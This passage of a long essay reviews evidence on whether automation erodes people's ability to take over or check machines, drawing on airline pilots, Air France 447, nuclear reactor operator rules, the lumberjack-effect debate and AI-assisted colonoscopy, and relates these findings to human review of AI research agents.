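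Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 70 measures of performance, so a few links would have appeared by chance. He found 12, all showing better flying by pilots with more recent practice, which is unlikely to be luck. About 77 per cent of the pilots thought automation had eroded their skills, but the examiner rated 78 per cent as flying to the standard the airline wanted. Both can be true, since a very good pilot can get worse and still be good. Gillen's pilots, by contrast, overrated themselves.

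Ebbatson suggested repeating the study with long-haul pilots, who land far less often. In 2014 Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar study, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline scheduled nearly all of them at random, which kept the most confident pilots from volunteering. When the autopilot failed before landing, 7 of the captains and 2 of the first officers strayed beyond the limits of the licence test. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

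*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, partly separates these explanations. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of precision on a hand-flown approach, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered significantly more than time since flight school or total hours flown.

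All these studies compare different pilots at a single point in time. Pilots who had recently flown by hand flew better, and long experience didn't make up for a lack of recent practice. This counts against the idea that the weaker pilots had simply never learned, but it doesn't show that practice caused the difference. Ebbatson notes that pilots have some choice about when to turn the autopilot off, so those who fly well by hand may do it more because they are good at it. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in ways other than practice. Settling the question would require assigning pilots to more or less hand-flying and testing them before and after. Ebbatson proposed a less demanding study that would follow the same pilots as they moved from manual to automated aircraft.

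### Air France 447

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skills. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people aboard. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, supports a more complicated explanation.

At about 2.00 a.m. Greenwich time, the captain listened to the handover between his two co-pilots and left the cockpit. The co-pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. His colleague had more than twice as many total hours. Both were awake and attending to the flight. At 2.06 the pilot flying warned the cabin crew about turbulence, and at 2.08 the pilots turned the aircraft slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

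By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the guidance bars disappeared. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode with fewer of the protections that normally stop a pilot from pulling the nose up too far. Otherwise, the aircraft was in level flight at 35,000 feet with both engines working.

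The pilot flying said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected it by moving the stick almost from stop to stop while also pulling the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and named the change of control mode. The crew had named the failure, but the BEA found that they did not connect it with the procedure for lost airspeed. The other pilot read out warning messages in no clear order, saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend.

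This worked briefly. At 2:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display became correct again, after 29 seconds of false readings. By 2:10:49 the pilot flying had the roll under control and the nose back to a little above 6 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded, and he set full power and pulled up. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

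The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the other pilot briefly took control, and the pilot flying took it back without announcing it. When the captain returned five seconds later, the aircraft was entering a descent of about 10,000 feet a minute. Then the speed readings failed again, and the stall warning stopped while the stall was at its deepest. Half a minute later the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings recovered, and the warning started again. A crew guided by the warning would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and the BEA found that the crew had never identified the stall.

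The large stick movements of the first ten seconds look like the overcorrections Bainbridge describes in inexperienced operators. But the pilot flying may not have lost a skill, because he may never have had much chance to acquire it. He qualified on his first airliner, an automated Airbus, in 2004. All three pilots had practised handling lost airspeed in a simulator within the previous training season, and he had done so less than four months before the accident. His stall exercises dated from his first Airbus course, and his later A330 and A340 courses covered only the differences between types. Only the captain's training record mentioned exercises at cruising altitude.

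The crew lost situation awareness at different moments. The co-pilots knew their position and the weather until the readings failed, then lost track of the situation while handling the failure. The captain had far more experience, but he arrived 97 seconds late, and within moments the instruments contradicted each other. His position was close to that of the supervisor whom Bainbridge's operators call for help.

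Startle, the involuntary jolt after a sudden event, may explain the first few seconds. It doesn't explain the whole accident well, because the pilot flying had largely steadied the aircraft within 44 seconds and pulled up again afterwards. Nobody can rule out that a new alarm startled him a second time, because flight recorders don't measure fear.

For comparison, when all the airspeed readings went wrong in Casner and colleagues' simulator, 15 of 16 very experienced pilots set off the stall warning, so setting it off was not unusual. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose when it first sounded, though they knew they were in an experiment. Accident reports also leave out the crews who coped. In 2008 a computer fault pushed the nose of another Airbus A330 sharply down in cruise, and its pilots disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. Ebbatson cites the case as proof that manual skill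 can survive in a highly automated cockpit.

### The advice to hand-fly

In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert that encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, on ordinary flights and in training. According to Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an economic analysis of how organisations keep people able to check machines, the FAA's reasons were that manual handling errors had increased and that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. Airlines were free to ignore the alert. A working group of government and industry recommended much the same later that year. In November 2013 the FAA published a binding rule to improve training in manual flying and in monitoring, but airlines did not have to comply with it until 2019.

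Three years after the alert, the Inspector General's auditors found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether airlines had given them more opportunities to do so since 2013. It is therefore unclear whether the advice had any effect.

The auditors did find reasons to expect less hand-flying. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automated navigation, and airlines had to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet to maintain the closer vertical spacing allowed there. The FAA was recommending manual practice while its own modernisation programme gave pilots fewer chances for it each year.

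Training in monitoring was no better. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to pilots' callouts. The 2013 rule required airlines to include monitoring in simulator sessions but not to grade it. Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) reported that the auditors asked the FAA for new guidance and standards, so that pilots would not rely too much on automation.

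Even if airlines had fully followed the advice, hand-flying probably would not have exercised the skills most at risk. Eleven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues sometimes turned the autopilot off but kept the flight director on for guidance, which Casner and colleagues think is probably not enough practice even for scanning the instruments. For the thinking skills, they recommended separate practice in navigation and in diagnosing failures, in flight or in recurrent training, and thought inexpensive computer simulators might be enough. They also suggested teaching pilots to monitor more actively, though they doubted that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. Hand-flying did keep the pilots' thoughts on the flight, so flying on raw data, without the flight director, may practise more than manual skills.

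A binding US federal rule, which Gan and Gan cite as current in 2026, bars airline pilots from serving unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the preceding 90 days. This is a practice floor, meaning that a person must have done the task recently to keep authority over it. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study worked for a European airline, but their 3.4 landings a month were about three times the American minimum. A quarter of them still flew outside the limits of the licence test.

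Air France 447 shows a second weakness. The more experienced of the two co-pilots had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio, days before the accident, to get the recent experience his qualification required. On the return flight, he needed to have practised flying by hand at 35,000 feet without reliable airspeed, and counting landings could not ensure that. Nuclear regulators require more, counting the whole shifts an operator has worked.

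## Reactor operators: compulsory practice and disputed experiments

In the United States, anyone who operates a nuclear reactor needs a personal licence, valid at one plant only, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators work the controls, and senior operators can also direct other operators. The FAA only advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but reactor operators without enough recent practice may not work the controls until they make up the shortfall.

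### What operators must do to keep a licence

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires an operator at a power plant to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every calendar quarter. At reactors that don't generate power, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

An operator who falls short of the required practice, perhaps after a long illness or a period of office work, must work 40 hours in the position they are returning to, under the direction of a licensed colleague. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. This refreshes the operator's skills and lets them learn what changed while they were away, such as which pumps are under repair.

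Operators must also keep requalifying. Each follows a training programme that lasts at most two years and starts again when it ends, sits a written examination and passes an operating test every year. For the test, examiners choose from a list in the eCFR that includes recognising alarms and working the controls in abnormal and emergency situations. The programme also includes rehearsals, some yearly and others every two years. These are some of them:

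| Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|
| Starting the reactor up and shutting it down | A malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction |
| Controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand during start-up and shutdown | A failed nuclear instrument |
| Changing the power by 10 per cent or more with the control rods on manual | A control rod in the wrong position |
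| Loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater | A break in the main steam line |

Operators can practise on a simulator what they don't do in the plant. According to the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, the NRC's simulator training requirements took effect in May 1987, four years after Bainbridge had called for frequent practice on realistic simulators. A plant may replace the standard list of events with its own programme if the NRC approves it, so not every crew rehearses the same events.

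### What the rules count

The quarterly quota measures time on shift. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, an operator is active if they hold a shift position that requires a licence, carry out its duties and are responsible for them. An operator could meet the quota on seven quiet nights while automatic controllers kept the plant steady. Bainbridge argued that this kind of monitoring does not maintain the skills needed to take over.

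The rehearsals come closer to what Bainbridge wanted, but they leave gaps. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while someone else works the controls, so the person a crew calls for help may not have worked the controls much lately. The rehearsal closest to her case, the malfunction of an automatic control system, happens only every two years.

The annual test is better evidence of ability than a count of shifts. But it covers a sample of events that the operator has trained for, and the NRC may accept the plant's own certificate that the operator passed. The test can't cover the unforeseen faults that worried Bainbridge.

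The rules show that a regulator can require a minimum amount of practice and check that operators complete it. They do not show that the NRC chose the right numbers. The regulation gives no reason for requiring seven shifts rather than four or twelve. All operators at US power reactors are under the same quota, so they can't be compared with a similar group that has none, and a good safety record might be due more to equipment or procedures. Experiments are needed to test whether automation makes people worse at taking over.

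### Losing track under full automation

The NRC's quota guards mainly against skill decay. Most of the experiments concern the faster loss of situation awareness that comes from being "out of the loop" while a machine does the work.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Some people kept more control over the decisions than others. When the expert system failed, they had to decide without it. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide, and those who had kept some control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people with full automation had stopped working out decisions and were only receiving them.

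The participants were students with nothing else to attend to, and the harm the experiment found was a delay. A delay can be fatal in a stalling aircraft but matters much less to someone who has a week to review a paper. The experiment also couldn't show skill decay, because a laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose an old skill.

If keeping some control helps, the obvious remedy is to automate only part of a task. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer. Situation awareness tended to be better with more automation, but the amount of automation had no steady relation to how well people coped when it failed.

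### Degree of automation

To compare such experiments, researchers need a measure of how much of the work a machine does. The degree of automation covers four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a greenhouse, a machine might measure the soil's moisture, work out that the tomatoes will be too dry by evening, decide to water them, and open the valve. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of these stages or leaves the person less say within one. For example, a machine that opens the valve unless the gardener objects is more automated than one that offers three watering plans for the gardener to choose from.

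This gives an order but not a scale, so nobody can say whether a machine that does all the analysis and none of the watering is more automated than one that does a little of each.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied if their difference was not statistically significant, and then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a better result, and −1 means that every increase went with a worse one. For workload, a negative correlation means that people found the job easier as automation increased.

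| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 (just short of significance) |

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". More automation helps while it works but makes the outcome worse when it fails. The method records only the direction of a difference, so the averages don't show how much worse people did.

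In five of the nine experiments, people were worse at taking over after more automation, and there was no loss in the other four. Only one, by Metzger and Parasuraman, tested professionals. They gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid for spotting aircraft on course to come too close to each other. When the aid was unreliable, the controllers tended to do better by hand than with it, but the difference was not significant.

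Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest fall where a machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a failure was about −0.9. They suggested that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation. This would matter a good deal for alignment researchers, since an AI agent that picks its own next experiment is well past the line. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Both used students, and Onnasch and Manzey, two of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis, helped to run both. The idea is plausible, but two experiments are limited evidence for it.

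### Professional crews in a simulated control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning came to doubt that any of this applied to real control rooms. They drew on research at the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme that tests working operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a talk subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", listed a series of Halden experiments on automation going back to 1997. In a response to another researcher that year, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so data from simple tasks can't be used to predict how people will perform in a plant. They wanted researchers to start from realistic settings and generalise from there.

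In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied eight crews of three professional operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Each crew went through four scenarios. The crews tested the valves that relieve excess pressure using a computerised procedure system, which carried out either none of the procedure or one of three increasing shares of it.

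During the test, which took about half an hour, one relief valve stuck open. The best response was to close a second valve in the same line. A disturbance, such as an electrical failure or a leak, then made the plant open its relief valves again. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened them once more. Each time, the crew had to stop the plant losing coolant through the stuck valve while handling the other problems.

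The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews responded, but their situation awareness improved with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. They welcomed a test with real operators in a complex setting, which their own 18 experiments had lacked, but they thought this test couldn't support such a strong conclusion.

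Wickens and colleagues objected, among other things, to how Jamieson and Skraaning had measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. This seems to me a fair criticism of the finding that awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that nobody has properly validated any measure of awareness for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself counted several kinds of operator error as signs of poor awareness. Both answers are fair, but the ratings still don't measure what an operator knew at the time.

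Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time or performance. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, though any such figure depends on the assumed size of the effect. A large loss now looks unlikely in this setting, but a small one could have gone undetected.

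The operators themselves, however, reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning warned that crews may simply dislike unfamiliar automation. Endsley found that people's ratings of their own awareness barely match objective measures, which also supports some caution about the reports.

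Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so no further analysis of their data could show whether automation improved it, as the lumberjack effect predicts. They did measure the other side of the trade-off, how operators performed when automation failed, which is what matters for takeover.

### What counts as a failure

The objection that led to the longest argument was that a valve had failed but the procedure system had not. Wickens and colleagues would have expected a failure in which the system became unavailable or suggested a wrong step. If the system keeps working, a more automated version might well help the crew deal with a stuck valve. Similarly, giving drivers a puncture would reveal little about whether they depend too much on satnav.

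Jamieson and Skraaning disagreed about what had happened. The stuck valve prevented the conditions for the procedure's next step from being met, so the automatic procedure could not continue and the crew had to deal with the result. At least one prominent defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that many real automation failures look like this.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, then used three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They separated faults inside the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from failures in which the automation works as designed but something it depends on gives it wrong information. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, a bad sensor reading set off an automatic function. They attributed a third group of problems to poor design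 for human users, such as a machine that changes mode without making this clear.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a different classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, but agreed that what matters to operators is whether the automation does its job. Any loss of support or wrong behaviour looks to operators like an automation failure, wherever the fault lies.

I think Skraaning and Jamieson have the stronger case on this point. When an experimenter switches off an aid without warning, people can see the failure at once. It is harder to notice that a machine is running smoothly on bad information, and this kind of failure seems closer to what a reviewer of AI research faces. An agent that trains and scores a model on contaminated data may have no fault in its code, and its report will look normal. Only two of the driving-automation experiments that Kanaan and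 Donmez reviewed used failures of this kind.

The 2020 study still has a weakness, because each crew met a stuck valve four times, and people usually miss a machine's first failure more often than later ones. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews hadn't learned a standard answer, since some never found the second valve and others found it late. But even a crew that doesn't know the answer has reason to expect trouble by the fourth scenario. Many laboratory experiments have the same weakness, because they also present several failures in one session.

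The dispute is still open. Jamieson and Skraaning remain sceptical, and Wickens and colleagues say the effect's relevance to complex work needs further research. The Halden researchers have since begun testing how operators respond when automation works as designed but receives misleading information. Outside this small group, people often cite the meta-analysis without mentioning the dispute. For example, Johnson (2025), a conference paper on human-centred industry, describes the trade-offs as clear based on the 2014 result.

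### Professionals and students

There is good evidence that automation helps trained professionals while it works. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, air traffic controllers did significantly better with a reliable aid than without one. Professionals can also lose track of an automated system, sometimes with terrible results. Crews had done so in about 58 per cent of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron collected in 2019, but such a list can't show whether less automation would have helped.

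The claim that each increase in automation makes people worse at taking over rests mainly on studies of students doing laboratory tasks. The one detailed test with reactor crews didn't find this effect, but the claim could still be true for professionals. The effect may be small in complex work. The crews' training may also have prepared them for stuck valves, and their written procedures told them what to check next. If training explains the null result, the result supports compulsory practice, and it would be a mistake to expect people without such practice to do as well.

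Alignment researchers fall somewhere between the two groups. They know their subject far better than a student knows a navigation task invented for an experiment. But the NRC requires operators to work regular shifts, take an annual test and rehearse responses to known faults, and a researcher who reviews AI agents' work may do none of these. Most research problems also have to be reasoned through, and Jamieson and Skraaning have questioned whether procedural training, the main kind in nuclear plants, prepares crews well for such problems.

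The experiments also don't test the problem that the NRC's quota addresses, because they varied what a machine did during a session and didn't follow people through months of work with it. Hospitals made such long-term studies possible when they gave endoscopists AI that marks polyps on the screen.

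## Endoscopists: finding polyps without AI after working with it

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, inspects the bowel wall while drawing the tube back, and removes growths called polyps before they can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

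*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that analyses the camera's picture during the examination, recognises the shape and structure of polyps, and puts a green box around anything suspicious. The endoscopist still steers the camera and decides whether the boxed area is a polyp. The AI can't mark a polyp that the camera never showed, such as one hidden behind a fold. This is a low degree of automation compared with an AI agent that chooses and runs its own experiments.

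### The fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well endoscopists found polyps without AI after they had become used to working with it. Four Polish centres had installed the AI in late November and December 2021 for a trial. The equipment automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while staff got used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

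Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, in procedures without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per colonoscopy did not change.

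Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment quoted by Scimex, a science news service. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

### What else could have lowered the rate

Patients in the later months were slightly younger than those in the earlier months (a median of 59 against 62), which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the estimate barely changed. But they adjusted for age only as under or over 60, and more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks differences between the patients probably still affect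 the result.

The patients changed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists weren't necessarily working harder, because the screening appointments had stopped. If they did hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no record of withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Zhou regards this as an important gap.

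The date of the colonoscopy determined which patients went without AI, so endoscopists could not keep the AI for difficult cases. This makes the selection of patients less worrying. However, Zhou points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned every patient in the later group.

In the later months, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also lower than the 28.4 per cent they had managed before they had any AI, though the difference could be chance. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about 8 points. The figures fit two explanations. The endoscopists may have got worse, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Or a change in patients or pace may have lowered the rate on all days, with the AI adding three points on the days it was running.

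The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4, so the women account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it would lower the overall rate only if the whole group's results had been unusually good in the months before the AI.

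Even if the AI did cause the fall, it is doubtful that the endoscopists lost a skill. They had used the AI for about three months and still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, so it would be surprising if decades of experience had faded that quickly. A change in habits or effort seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. If that habit carries over to days without AI, patients are worse off on those days, but a reminder to search the whole picture might be enough to correct it. Gan and Gan also point out that the study can't separate loss of skill from changes in effort or in the patients.

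### The letters and the reply

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the endoscopists had reallocated their skill. In their view, when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They thought this harmful only if hospitals let the remaining human abilities lapse. They recommended that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with the AI off. The Polish figures show little sign that such a shift helped, since detection with the AI on was no better than before.

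Levartovsky and Kopylov were more concerned about trainees, who might never learn to search properly if they get used to waiting for the AI to draw a box. They also wanted sessions without AI. They pointed to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and that the Polish detection rate left out.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori agreed in their published reply that the loss might be larger for these lesions and that evidence on trainees was scarce. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said trials were needed to determine whether the effect was real. Their reply was much more cautious than their remarks to the press.

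The Polish centres were already doing regular work without AI, because the trial turned the AI off on some days, and the fall in the detection rate occurred on those days. Neither the letters nor the reply addressed this problem with the proposal for regular work without AI. If the AI caused the fall, unaided work alone did not protect the endoscopists. They may have needed feedback on what they were missing, or some reason to treat the unaided days as practice.

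### Later studies in Norway, Japan and the United States

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than those in which they found an adenoma, which a laboratory has to confirm.

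| Endoscopists | What counted | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists did better while the AI was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the starting odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range is consistent with a small loss, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate would probably have shown up.

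But the two studies measure slightly different things. A change in how many tiny adenomas endoscopists find would affect the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped.

The Norwegian endoscopists with the most experience may never have relied on the AI much, because it didn't improve their results. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while most late-career ones found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. Endoscopists who ignore the alerts have little to lose when the AI is removed. The sample is small, and what people say in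 an interview may differ from what they do during a procedure.

The Japanese evidence is harder to reconcile with Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its endoscopists, like the Polish ones, alternated between working with and without it. The study matched 2,356 procedures with AI to 2,356 without, and found no decline in detection in the unaided procedures. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved even without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. But the endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

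Two Oxford-funded researchers read the same data less favourably in the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). In the group without AI, endoscopists found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suggest that the AI may distract endoscopists from dangerous growths with trivial ones. The patients were not randomised, so those examined without AI may have been sicker in some way that the matching did not account for.

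Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because endoscopists who have used it may do worse in the comparison group, where they work without it. A large American study gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole benefit. According to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, 42 hospitals and clinics for military veterans received AI devices in a randomised rollout, and 97 others served as controls. Endoscopists at the control sites had no devices from the rollout to become dependent on. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 22 per cent higher where the AI was available. The study compared sites with and without devices, so it doesn't show how the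 endoscopists who received AI would do if they lost it.

There is even less evidence outside endoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for research on AI and clinical reasoning and found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. But expecting help is different from losing the ability to work without it, and the Polish endoscopists could see that the AI was off.

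### Learning from the AI

Some researchers think AI can teach endoscopists. In Kraków, Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained group also found more sessile serrated lesions (12.5 against 7.1 per cent). Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts had given this group a habit of looking carefully. Consistent with that, the group took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although 38 per cent of the withdrawal times were missing.

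This is the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov feared for trainees, and it concerns skill formation, which the Polish study couldn't test. However, the comparison covered 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, who weren't randomly assigned to their training, so it is less reliable than it looks. Orzeszko and colleagues note that detection rates among trainees elsewhere ranged from 14 to 36 per cent. With so much variation, one talented person in a group of three could produce a five-point gap.

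Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, studied a different task, judging by eye what kind of polyp the endoscopist has found. Over about four years in Montreal, the odds of a correct judgement rose by 3.4 per cent a month when endoscopists used AI. Without AI they rose by 1.1 per cent a month, which could be chance. Oleksiw and colleagues think this supports the idea that endoscopists learn from the AI. But the clear improvement came while the AI was on, so the endoscopists may only have learned when to trust it. If they had become better at judging polyps, their unaided judgements should also have improved, but the unaided figures are a poor test of this because 12 of the 30 endoscopists never used the AI.

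### Why anyone noticed

Researchers could argue about the Polish endoscopists because a laboratory, rather than the endoscopist, determines whether the tissue is an adenoma, and hospitals already use the detection rate to judge quality. Alignment research has few outcomes that can be counted this way. But the detection rate is useful only while it reflects careful inspection, and the Oxford letter warns that AI may weaken that link by adding tiny adenomas to the total without making anyone look more thoroughly.

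The centres also kept doing some colonoscopies without the AI. This let Budzyń and colleagues measure unaided checking skill, meaning how well a person detects a specified kind of error without the automated checker. The measurement was a by-product of a trial designed to find out whether AI helps. If the centres had used the AI every day, their records would have shown the detection rate falling from 28.4 to about 25 per cent, a drop small enough to put down to chance, and no one would have known how well the endoscopists did on their own.

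## Programmers: learning and reviewing code with AI

Programming is the closest of these occupations to alignment research, because a research agent spends much of its time writing and running code. AI also does more of a programmer's job than of an endoscopist's. The polyp detector only marks a spot on the screen, but a coding agent can plan a feature, write it across many files, test it and correct its own mistakes. The programmer still has to say what the program should do and decide whether to accept the result.

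Programmers also have to keep learning as new languages and tools appear, so they provide evidence about skills that never form as well as skills that fade.

### From writing code to judging it

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who write, design and program for a living. It argues that knowledge workers are moving from producing work to evaluating it, much as plant operators moved from controlling a process to monitoring it. It appears to be the first paper to work this out in detail, though it credits Endsley with drawing a similar parallel earlier, and others had already called the evaluator's role "critical integration".

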